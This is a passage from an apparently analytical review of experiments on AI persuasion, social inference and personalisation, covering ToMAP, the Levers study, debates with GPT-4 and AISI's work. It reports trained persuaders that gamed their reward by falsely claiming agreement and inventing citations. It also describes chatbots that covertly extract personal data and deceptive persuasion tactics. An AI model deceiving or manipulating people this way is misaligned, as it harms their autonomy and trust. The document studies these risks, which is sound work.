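The two models that failed the questions also failed the tasks. Among the other four, the model with the highest question score did worst on the tasks, and the one with the lowest did best. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are consistent with question scores predicting task performance only at the low end.

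Results on individual tasks show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 52% of tasks when it had answered the matching questions correctly and on 31% when it hadn't. For GPT-5, the figures were 82% and 73%, so its answers did little to predict whether it would succeed. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 is different, but they suggest that training models to act as agents may make tasks in that format easier.

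This counts against the broader idea that models can't plan changes in what others believe, but it doesn't refute the MindGames results. The characters go wherever the model sends them and have no preferences or secrets for it to discover, so the tasks resemble revealed games, in which o3 also did better than people. GPT-5 may still have used shortcuts, and its success varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which makes a single general skill less likely. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human participants used a drag-and-drop display after people did badly on a text version in a pilot.

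### Scripted conversations

Other researchers have tried to test the same abilities without a human target. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions about 525 scripted dialogues. In one, Bob wants Alice to come on a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping. The questions cover what each of them wants, believes and intends, which strategy Bob will use next, and whether a given strategy is effective.

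GPT-4o recognised what the persuader wanted, which stays the same throughout a dialogue, 99% of the time. It did much worse at judging whether the other person was likely to agree, which changes during the dialogue. It scored 50% on this, or 69% when it reasoned step by step, compared with 85% for people. It predicted the persuader's next strategy 73% of the time, compared with 87% for people. The human figures come from only three graduate students, and a language model supplied many of the answers counted as correct after the researchers had labelled a small set by hand.

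PersuasiveToM is a social benchmark about persuasion rather than a persuasion game. The correct next strategy is whatever Bob, the persuader, does in the script, even if another approach would have worked better on a real Alice, the person he is persuading. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model only observes the conversation.

*ToMELP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also has language models write the next message. It uses the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from the 1980s that distinguishes two routes by which people process a message. On the central route they weigh the evidence, and on the peripheral route they rely on cues such as authority, popularity or scarcity. For each of 1,829 points in a dialogue, a language model infers both speakers' mental states, picks a strategy, and writes a message for one route or the other. Another language model then rates from 0 to 2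 how far the message would change the listener's attitude.

| Model | Inferring mental states (0–2) | Attitude change without its inferences | Attitude change with its inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.50 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.13 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was second best at inferring mental states but second worst at changing attitudes. Qwen2.5 7B was poor at inference but almost as persuasive as ChatGPT-5.2. Five models are too few to show much about any general relationship. Comparisons within each model are more informative. Every model became at least slightly more persuasive when its own inferences were added to the prompt, much as reminders helped on SimpleToM. The gains were more consistent for messages that relied on cues than for those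 that relied on evidence.

That difference matters for manipulation because cues such as false scarcity can work without giving anyone a good reason. Moore and colleagues predict that people will outdo models like o3 when the target thinks carefully, since a careful listener should respond better to arguments that fit. Neither result establishes this for real listeners, because Moore and colleagues did not test their prediction in MindGames, and Wang and colleagues did not check the model judge's ratings against human ones.

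### Training a persuader to consider its opponent

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) trained a small, three-billion-parameter model to persuade another language model. The persuader earned a reward whenever its message increased the target's agreement with a claim. One version learned from this reward alone. Another, called ToMAP, also received a list of likely objections and a prediction of how far the target agreed with each.

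Averaged over three sets of topics and three target models, ToMAP raised agreement by 17.5 points on a 100-point scale. The version without information about its target raised it by 13.8 points, and the untrained model by 11.8. ToMAP also did better than GPT-4o (12.5) and about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-R1 (17.0).

This evidence appears to establish a causal link between understanding a target and persuading it, but Han and colleagues also tested ToMAP with wrong information. The table gives the change in agreement when the target was Qwen2.5 7B, the model ToMAP had trained against.

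| Version | ChangeMyView topics | Anthropic topics | args.me topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without opponent information | 16.4 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| Trained with likely objections only | 15.6 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| ToMAP, given random attitudes | 21.6 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| ToMAP, given predicted attitudes | 23.0 | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| ToMAP, given true attitudes | 23.6 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

ToMAP's advantage over the version without opponent information was about 7 points, and replacing its predictions of the target's attitudes with random ones reduced that by only 1.2 to 1.6 points. Using the target's true attitudes gave no consistent improvement over the predictions. Most of the advantage therefore can't come from information about this particular target's views. Training with the extra information may have made ToMAP better at arguing in general. It reasoned at greater length before writing, repeated itself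 less, and more often conceded a point or answered an objection in advance.

Early in the project, the trained persuaders also learned to cheat by claiming that the target had agreed when it hadn't and by citing scientific papers that don't exist. Han and colleagues reduced this by adjusting the prompts and rewards, but don't consider the problem solved. A reward for changing a target's mind can evidently teach a model to deceive the target, whether or not the model learns anything about it.

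### Do simulated targets react like people?

The results for ToMELP and ToMAP matter for manipulation risk only if model judges and model targets respond roughly as people do. MindGames shows that a simulated target can fail badly at this. In hidden games, people won far more often than o3 against the program, but o3 did better than people against human targets, so an evaluator who used only the program would have ranked the two persuaders wrongly. The program differs from people by design, because Moore and colleagues made it ignore everything except relevant facts, but a language model may differ from people in ways that nobody chose.

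Language models differ in which persuaders work best on them. On every set of topics in Han and colleagues' experiments, the persuader trained without opponent information ranked first of seven against Llama 3.1 8B and last against Phi-4. These two rankings can't both match the one that human targets would produce. Dementaviciute and colleagues found low agreement between automated persuasion tests, which suggests that this kind of disagreement is widespread. Models can also agree with both a claim and its opposite, so Han and colleagues had to ask about both and combine the answers.

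In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had people check a simulated target's reactions. They showed 45 participants conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade a small Llama model, and the participants mostly found the Llama model's changes of opinion reasonable in direction and size. This is encouraging, but participants could find a reaction reasonable even if they would have reacted differently themselves. Cheng and You also cite an earlier study by Anthropic researchers, in which a model's ratings of the persuasiveness of arguments did not match human judgements well.

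A more direct check would be to give the same messages to people and to simulated targets, and compare how much each group's opinions changed. A developer choosing which models to examine more closely would only need the persuaders to rank in about the same order with both groups, even if the simulated targets didn't match every individual.

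## Experiments on changing people's opinions and actions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion use people as targets, so their results don't depend on simulated listeners reacting as people would. Three of them come from overlapping teams at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, each with Kobi Hackenburg as first author. The teams varied the model, its training, its instructions and how much it could write, but didn't measure the models' social abilities. Some of these comparisons still hint at whether reading people helped the models persuade.

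### What moved opinions in the Levers study

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 42,357 people in the UK talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, such as that Britain should lift the two-child cap on benefits. They then exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two rounds and still get their fee, but on average they stayed for seven.

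A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6 for a 200-word message from the same model. The conversation may have been more persuasive because the model could respond to what the person said, or because it had room for more arguments.

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The baseline instruction told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and the table compares the other instructions with this baseline. A claim is a statement that someone could check, such as a statistic.

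| Instruction | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a debater | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then argue | −1.5 | 2.4 |
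| Be as persuasive as you can (basic) | – | 4.3 |

The two instructions that did worst depend most on understanding the person. For "listen first", which campaigners call deep canvassing, the model asked open questions, repeated back what it heard, and offered evidence only once it knew the person's view. For the moral appeal, it had to find out what the person valued and present the policy in those terms. Both still had some effect, and listening first moved opinions by about 7 points. Listening leaves less time for arguing in a nine-minute conversation, so the result compares listening with arguing and is only weak evidence about whether a model that understood the answers better would have been more persuasive.

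The number of claims explains much of the difference between strategies. Across the eight instructions, it had a correlation of 0.77 with persuasion, although with so few instructions the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across combinations of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, or 75% among commercial models.

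Claims don't explain everything, however. The instruction to show that other people agree produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic one, with no gain in persuasion. Differences between models are also hard to explain by claims alone. These are the results for the four commercial models in the third experiment when they were giving facts and evidence:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate | Change in opinion (points) |
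|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

Grok-3 made the most claims but came third. Its claims may have been less relevant, or people may have found it hard to take in so many. It may also have been worse at judging what would matter to the person it was talking to. If so, a good social test could help explain the gap.

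Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were on average 1.6 points more persuasive, but this relationship was not reliable among commercial models. Across all instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The two versions are thought to be the same size. If so, the difference must come from OpenAI's later training, and a test of persuasiveness would have to pick up the effects of such training as well as size.

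### A predictor of people's reactions

One of the training methods comes close to social inference. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw the one predicted to move their opinion most. The method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that the open models achieved without it. A small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing.

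The extra claims explain little of that gain. The chosen replies contained about 1.2 more claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would add less than half a point. The predictor may have used what people had said to work out what would persuade them, or it may have learned which kinds of reply persuade almost anyone, such as clear ones that answer an objection directly. Hiding the person's messages from the predictor would help distinguish these explanations, much as random attitudes did for Han and colleagues' ToMAP. If most of the gain remained, the predictor would have learned more about persuasive writing than about people. The same method added only 0.6 points on commercial models.

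### Errors among the claims

In the Levers study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that models which must keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones. False claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up evidence whenever this would help, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

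Combining the most effective model, training and instructions gave an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. It is hard to say how much of the effect was due to manipulation, because a person given 22 claims in nine minutes can't check them, and some of the false ones may have helped persuade them.

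### Models against expert persuaders

If reading people mattered a great deal in these conversations, we might expect experienced human persuaders to have an advantage. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to give information. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

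| Persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. The last row of the table compares them with the models in the same experiment. In that experiment, their gap before coaching was 6.0 points,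 not the 4.6 in the table, which uses an average over three experiments.

The models' main advantage was volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

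The number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion across 13 groups of humans and models. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was barely related to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). This makes it less likely that Grok-3's errors held it back in the earlier study.

The debaters seem to have had a skill that counting claims doesn't measure. After coaching, they made four to five claims per conversation, by a rough calculation from the coaching figures. The slowed-down models made about 12 in messages of similar length but were no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues included these models in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than their number of claims would suggest, though this fell just short of statistical significance. The debaters may have chosen points that suited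 the listener, or explained fewer points better.

The small differences between individual humans, however, suggest that understanding other people does not have a large effect on persuasiveness. Within the human groups, the estimated standard deviation in persuasiveness was about 0.7 points, and the researchers detected no differences among the debaters. The persuaders must have varied in this ability, so a large effect should have produced a wider spread. The estimate is imprecise because ordinary people had only about eight conversations each. The groups differed by several points, but they also differed in practice, preparation and pay.

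Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model. Some models were more accurate than the human groups, while others were much less accurate. Six models are too few to show whether social ability explains any of these differences in persuasiveness or accuracy.

### Feeling understood

After each conversation, participants rated their partner, including on whether they felt understood. The models were rated highly on this question, which would seem to be evidence of social skill. In a later experiment on fundraising, people rated Claude as more empathetic than professional canvassers.

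The experiment with slower, shorter replies gives a reason to read these ratings cautiously. Limiting the models this way lowered ratings of feeling understood by 6.8 points, although it didn't change the models' knowledge of people. A longer reply has more room to acknowledge what somebody said, and people who find a partner convincing may rate that partner highly on everything. Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people learned fell more, by about 11.8 points each, and enjoyment fell by 6.4. People rated the limited models as 7.5 points more human-like, but that didn't make up for the lost information.

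People can also feel understood by someone who doesn't understand them. A fortune-teller can impress many listeners by telling them they are outgoing at times but shy at others. To find out whether a model understood its listeners, researchers could have it write down what it thinks each person believes and cares about, then compare this with what the person reports. If a model guessed accurately and was also more persuasive, that would be better evidence of a link between understanding people and persuading them than high ratings for empathy would be.

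In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or listening than on facts. These conversations weren't noticeably more persuasive than the rest. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized one. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment by Santoro and colleagues in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

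### Donations and petitions

Scammers care more about getting money than changing opinions, so the fourth experiment in the study of experts measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Most of Claude's advantage came from larger gifts, though slightly more people also gave something.

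The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type, and much of their usual work depends on voices and faces. The researchers had also given Claude a strategy that earlier work had found effective, which was to explain concretely what a donation achieves. The experiment shows that a model can raise money in a text conversation, but it can't show how much the model's ability to read the donor contributed.

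Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied actions more systematically in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Models tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on the petition site and submitted the form. Compared with neutral conversations, signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also donated about 8 pence more from a bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

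Conversations that changed people's opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with how much their opinions changed (0.87 and 0.85), but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

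Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the least effective for getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A mixed strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The choice of strategy still mattered less than having the conversation, since even the least effective strategy produced many signatures.

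Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had, which may be part of the explanation. Someone who agrees that facial recognition is dangerous has little to learn from statistics about it, but may still need prompting to sign the petition.

The mixed strategy's success may be a sign of social inference, because a model could use what it learned about a person to pick the right technique. But the mixed strategy beat the best single strategy by only 2.5 points, and it may have worked by combining several techniques on everyone. In the Levers study, the mixed strategy did worse than just giving facts.

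Some of the techniques for getting signatures come closer to manipulation than giving facts does. Leading someone through small commitments can make refusal feel inconsistent, even if the person has heard no new reason to sign. The models also had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. The experiments counted signatures, so they can't show how many people would have signed after a day's thought.

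### What this means for a single score

A social benchmark gives each model one score, and that score can't predict opinions and actions equally well if the two are unrelated. Suppose that, across models, there is no correlation at all between the ability to change opinions and the ability to get people to act. A test's correlations with the two outcomes must then satisfy

r(test, opinions)² + r(test, actions)² ≤ 1

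If changes of opinion and actions are uncorrelated, a test that correlated with one at 0.8 could correlate with the other at no more than 0.6, and a perfect predictor of one would be useless for predicting the other. The same limit applies to a persuasion experiment that a developer uses to measure manipulation in general. An evaluator who measured only opinions would have identified presenting facts about the issue as a particularly dangerous strategy, and missed that other strategies produced more signatures.

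The correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 are too uncertain to show that the two abilities are unrelated. With 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is even wider. The combinations also mixed models with instructions, so they don't directly show whether the models that are best at changing opinions are also best at prompting action. The five models in the first experiment and four in the second are too few to tell. The stronger evidence is that giving facts about the issue worked well for one outcome and badly for the other.

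Developers could deal with this by choosing the outcome first. Google's manipulation level, for example, refers to changes in both beliefs and behaviour, so a benchmark offered as evidence would need to predict both. For fraud, the relevant outcome would be whether people hand over money or passwords in a safe simulation. Developers would have to revalidate a test that predicted political opinions before using it to assess fraud risk.

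### Why social skill may still matter

These results link persuasion to facts and speed, but they don't show how much understanding people matters. The researchers randomly assigned strategies, training methods and reply lengths, but not social ability. If all the models already understood people well enough to persuade them, comparing them would not reveal how much that understanding contributed.

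The leading models in these experiments may all have enough social understanding already that more would add little to their persuasiveness. To discuss a petition or a policy, a model has to recognise an objection, notice whether someone is changing their mind, and avoid insulting them. A model that couldn't do this might be unpersuasive however many facts it had.

The Levers study could help test this, because it included models with as few as half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B). Persuasion rose with size among the open models that had the same conversational training, and social understanding probably did too. Researchers could give these models a set of social questions and compare the scores with the published effects on opinion. With 17 models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Model size could easily explain a correlation too, so the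 comparison would be more useful for finding the minimum social ability that persuasion requires than for showing that more ability makes a model more persuasive.

Making more claims may also compensate for a lack of insight into the person being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims persuade: each claim may add a little, a larger number may raise the chance of hitting on an argument the person cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the second explanation is right, finding out what someone cares about matters less for a model that can make 37 claims than for a persuader who can make only four and has to choose them well. This would be consistent with the finding that the debaters tied with models that made more than twice as many claims.

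Understanding the individual probably also matters less on political issues, since a good argument for a policy may work on many different people. In the Levers study, giving models information about the person made them only slightly more persuasive. By contrast, a caller posing as a bank's fraud department has to notice when a pensioner becomes suspicious and find something that reassures her, because citing statistics won't win her trust.

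These experiments therefore give developers a reason to doubt that a social benchmark would add much to predictions of how well leading models argue about policy. They are much weaker evidence about manipulation that depends on one person's fears or attachments, because none of them tested it.

### From paid conversations to real campaigns

All three studies paid their participants, whereas a real campaign would have to attract people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them. A mediocre message that reaches ten million people can therefore have a larger total effect than a very persuasive conversation held with a thousand.

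The actions also required little of participants. Signing a petition takes a minute and an email address, and no participant in the fundraising experiment could lose more than a £1 bonus. Linch argues that the fundraising study overstates its results because people may decide quite differently about larger sums of their own money. Experimenters can't ethically try to talk people out of their savings, so evidence on high-stakes actions will have to come partly from records of real fraud.

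Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. In the Levers study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study of experts, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign might therefore need to repeat its conversations shortly before a vote. Fading matters less to a scammer, because the victim only has to believe the story until the money has gone.

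Simon describes more worrying evidence from outside the usual laboratory setting. In an experiment during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, conversations with a model changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements do. The participants knew they were taking part in research, but they faced a real choice.

Laboratory rules may also make models less persuasive in experiments than they could be elsewhere. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments like those posted on the forum ChangeMyView. In OpenAI's test, paid raters placed the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the forum itself, the model reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The two tests measured different things, so the gap isn't a clean estimate of how much laboratory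 tests understate persuasiveness. The Zurich accounts invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim, which an ordinary experiment would not allow. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion won't follow research rules either.

Campaigns and scammers usually have to interrupt strangers, most of whom ignore them, so the difficulty of getting attention gives people some protection. It gives less protection against an assistant that someone already consults every day, which has their attention and perhaps their trust. The conversations in these experiments lasted 7 to 14 minutes, no longer than many people's ordinary chats with an assistant. But the participants were talking to strangers, so the experiments don't show how much more or less a familiar assistant could change their minds.

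## Experiments on knowing the target

If models persuade people partly by working out what those people are like, then giving a model accurate information about someone should make it more persuasive. Personalisation experiments test this by randomly deciding whether the model gets data about the person. They also give a rough upper limit on how much guessing could help, since a model that guesses someone's age or politics will rarely do better than one that has been told. But this limit applies only to the facts the researchers supplied and to models that use those facts equally well.

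### Personal data in the Levers study

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising conversations about political issues:

- They put the person's opinion rating, and the person's written reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
- They fine-tuned models on successful conversations, about half of which came with personal data. The data covered the person's rating and reasons, plus nine other items, such as age, party, trust in AI and how important the issue was to them.
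- They gave the same data to the predictor that chose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personal data added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and the true figure probably lies between 0.2 and 0.6. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data made it about 5% more effective. Judging by the link between factual claims and persuasion in the same study, this data had about the same effect as one or two extra claims.

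The third method also gives some evidence on whether the predictor had learned about people or about persuasive writing. The researchers randomly withheld the personal data in half of the conversations, which made less than a point of difference. The predictor may therefore have mostly picked replies that work on many people, although it still had access to whatever the person had written in the conversation.

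The same caveat applies to all three methods. A model with no background data can still learn about the person over several rounds, and someone discussing the two-child benefit cap may mention in their first message that they have three children. The small gain shows that background data add little to a conversation, not that a model would do just as well if it ignored what people told it.

### Single messages

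A model that sends a single message can't learn anything about its target along the way. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages for 8,587 people in the United States. Microtargeting means tailoring messages to individuals or small groups using data about them. Some participants got a message tailored to between one and nine of their real attributes, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Others got a message tailored to attributes they didn't have, or one written for people in general. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved support for the policy, compared with no message.

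| Issue | Untargeted | Tailored to correct data | Tailored to wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The untargeted messages did best on average, but their lead over correctly tailored ones could be due to chance. The 1.7-point difference between messages tailored with correct data and those tailored with wrong data could also be due to chance. Knowing more about the person didn't clearly help either, since each additional attribute added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

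Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same whoever reads it. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or it may have stereotyped them by treating everyone in a group as its typical member. The first explanation would make social understanding fairly useless for this task. The other two are failures of social understanding, so a model that understood people better might do better than GPT-4.

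*Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) agrees with the two critics that the result doesn't show personalisation can't work, and repeats that the result may be a lower bound. GPT-4 wrote those messages in July 2023. But the Levers study, which included GPT-4.5 and ran until May 2025, still found a gain of less than a point.

Other experiments have conflicting results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), found that pop-up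 warnings didn't remove this advantage. Personality may predict which appeal will work on someone better than age or party does. Ads also have little room for evidence, so tone may matter more in them than in a 200-word argument.

### GPT-4 in debates

The best-known evidence that personal data help a great deal comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people in the United States debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, in three short timed stages. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after debating.

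The outcome was the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent's side after the debate. The baseline was debates between two people without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |

The 81% figure compares a model that has data with people who don't, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using a model. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the data. The odds were about 49% higher with data (1.81 ÷ 1.22), and the difference was just significant (p = 0.04). A rough calculation from that p-value suggests the true increase could be anywhere from about 2% to more than 100%. Only about 150 people debated each version, and in experiments this small, an effect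 that barely reaches significance is often an overestimate.

Later writers have overstated the result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation "a decisive factor" and says GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate when it had personal data. That figure restates the 81%, since odds of 1.81 to 1 are a 64.4% chance. It is how often GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human opponent without data, excluding ties. The same calculation for GPT-4 with data against GPT-4 without data gives about 60%.

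Participants also argued for an assigned side during the debate, and they tended to move towards it except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal data. It may have kept them from persuading themselves of their assigned position, which is useful to a persuader but different from persuading someone who is only listening.

It is unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between its debates with the data and those without. They suspect that it raised different issues, which would be a sign of social inference. For example, a model that knows its opponent is unemployed might argue about jobs. Human debaters showed no detectable benefit from the same data, but they had only three or four minutes per stage to read the profile, think of a use for it and type.

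### Why the results differ

The three main experiments differ in almost everything that could matter.

| | Format | What the model knew | People | Effect of personal data on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One message | One to nine attributes | 8,587 | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Three-stage debate | Six attributes | 900 | 49% higher odds, p = 0.04 |
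| Hackenburg and colleagues | Up to ten rounds of conversation | Opinion and reasons, often with nine other items | Tens of thousands | +0.43 points |

The format probably explains some of the disagreement. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so it had to choose a single point, and information about the opponent could help it choose. Models in the longer Levers conversations could make many claims and had less need to choose. The amount of information about the target doesn't explain the pattern, since the models in the Levers study had the most and gained little. Sample size may explain the rest. The plausible range for the effect in the debates extends almost to zero, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other.

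The usual way to settle this would be to pool more studies, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one that explicitly implemented personalisation.

I put the most weight on the Levers study because it is by far the largest and its comparison is clean. But it covers political opinions, and background data may matter much more when they bear directly on the decision. In MindGames, o3 seemed to benefit much more from seeing what people knew and valued, though that result is uncertain.

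### Guessing what people don't reveal

A manipulator often has no prior information about the target and has to infer it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this with a game in which one player tries to guess hidden personal facts about another, who is told either to be honest or to lie. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on this work, which covers 5,060 conversations and 35 models. People guessed correctly 53% of the time, the best frontier model about 57%, and a fine-tuned open-weight model up to 74%.

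How impressive these scores are depends on how often guessing would be right. If each fact had two equally likely values, guessing would be right half the time. In that case, people would have covered 6% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy, the best frontier model 14%, and the fine-tuned model 48%. If there were more possible values, all three scores would be more impressive. The best frontier model's 57% is also the highest of many scores, so luck may have raised it a little.

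These figures don't show whether accuracy rose with general capability across the 35 models. If chance was 50%, accuracy can't have risen far, because even the best frontier model was only 7 points above chance. Fine-tuning evidently mattered more. This is a problem for using a social benchmark as a warning sign, because a score from before the fine-tuning would give no indication of the 74%. However, the fine-tuned model may have learned patterns specific to the game, such as how its players tend to lie. A test on new facts and a different group of people would help rule this out.

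The game is partly a test of lie detection. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that people detect deception barely above chance and that automated methods now reliably do better. A score of 53% is about what one would expect from people whose opponents may be lying.

Outside a game, most people have little reason to lie about themselves to a friendly chatbot, so a model can learn about them just by getting them to talk. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), researchers wrote instructions for a chatbot that secretly tries to learn a user's location, age and sex. The chatbot invents personal experiences and follows them with subtle questions so that the user will share their own. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* quotes researcher William Seymour on the "huge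 gap" between users' awareness of privacy risks and what they share.

People may reveal information even when they have a reason to withhold it. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of AISI describes earlier games with 16,000 participants, who had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI. Gausen says the models were "superhuman" at extracting secrets. This is compatible with the best frontier model's 57%, because getting someone to reveal a fact is a different skill from judging whether they are telling the truth. Multiple-choice social tests don't measure either skill well.

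### What a correct guess is worth

An invented example shows how accuracy turns into influence. Suppose that tailoring a message adds 2 points when the model guesses correctly which of two types a person is, and costs 2 points when it guesses wrongly. If a is the model's accuracy, the average gain is

2a − 2(1 − a) = 4a − 2

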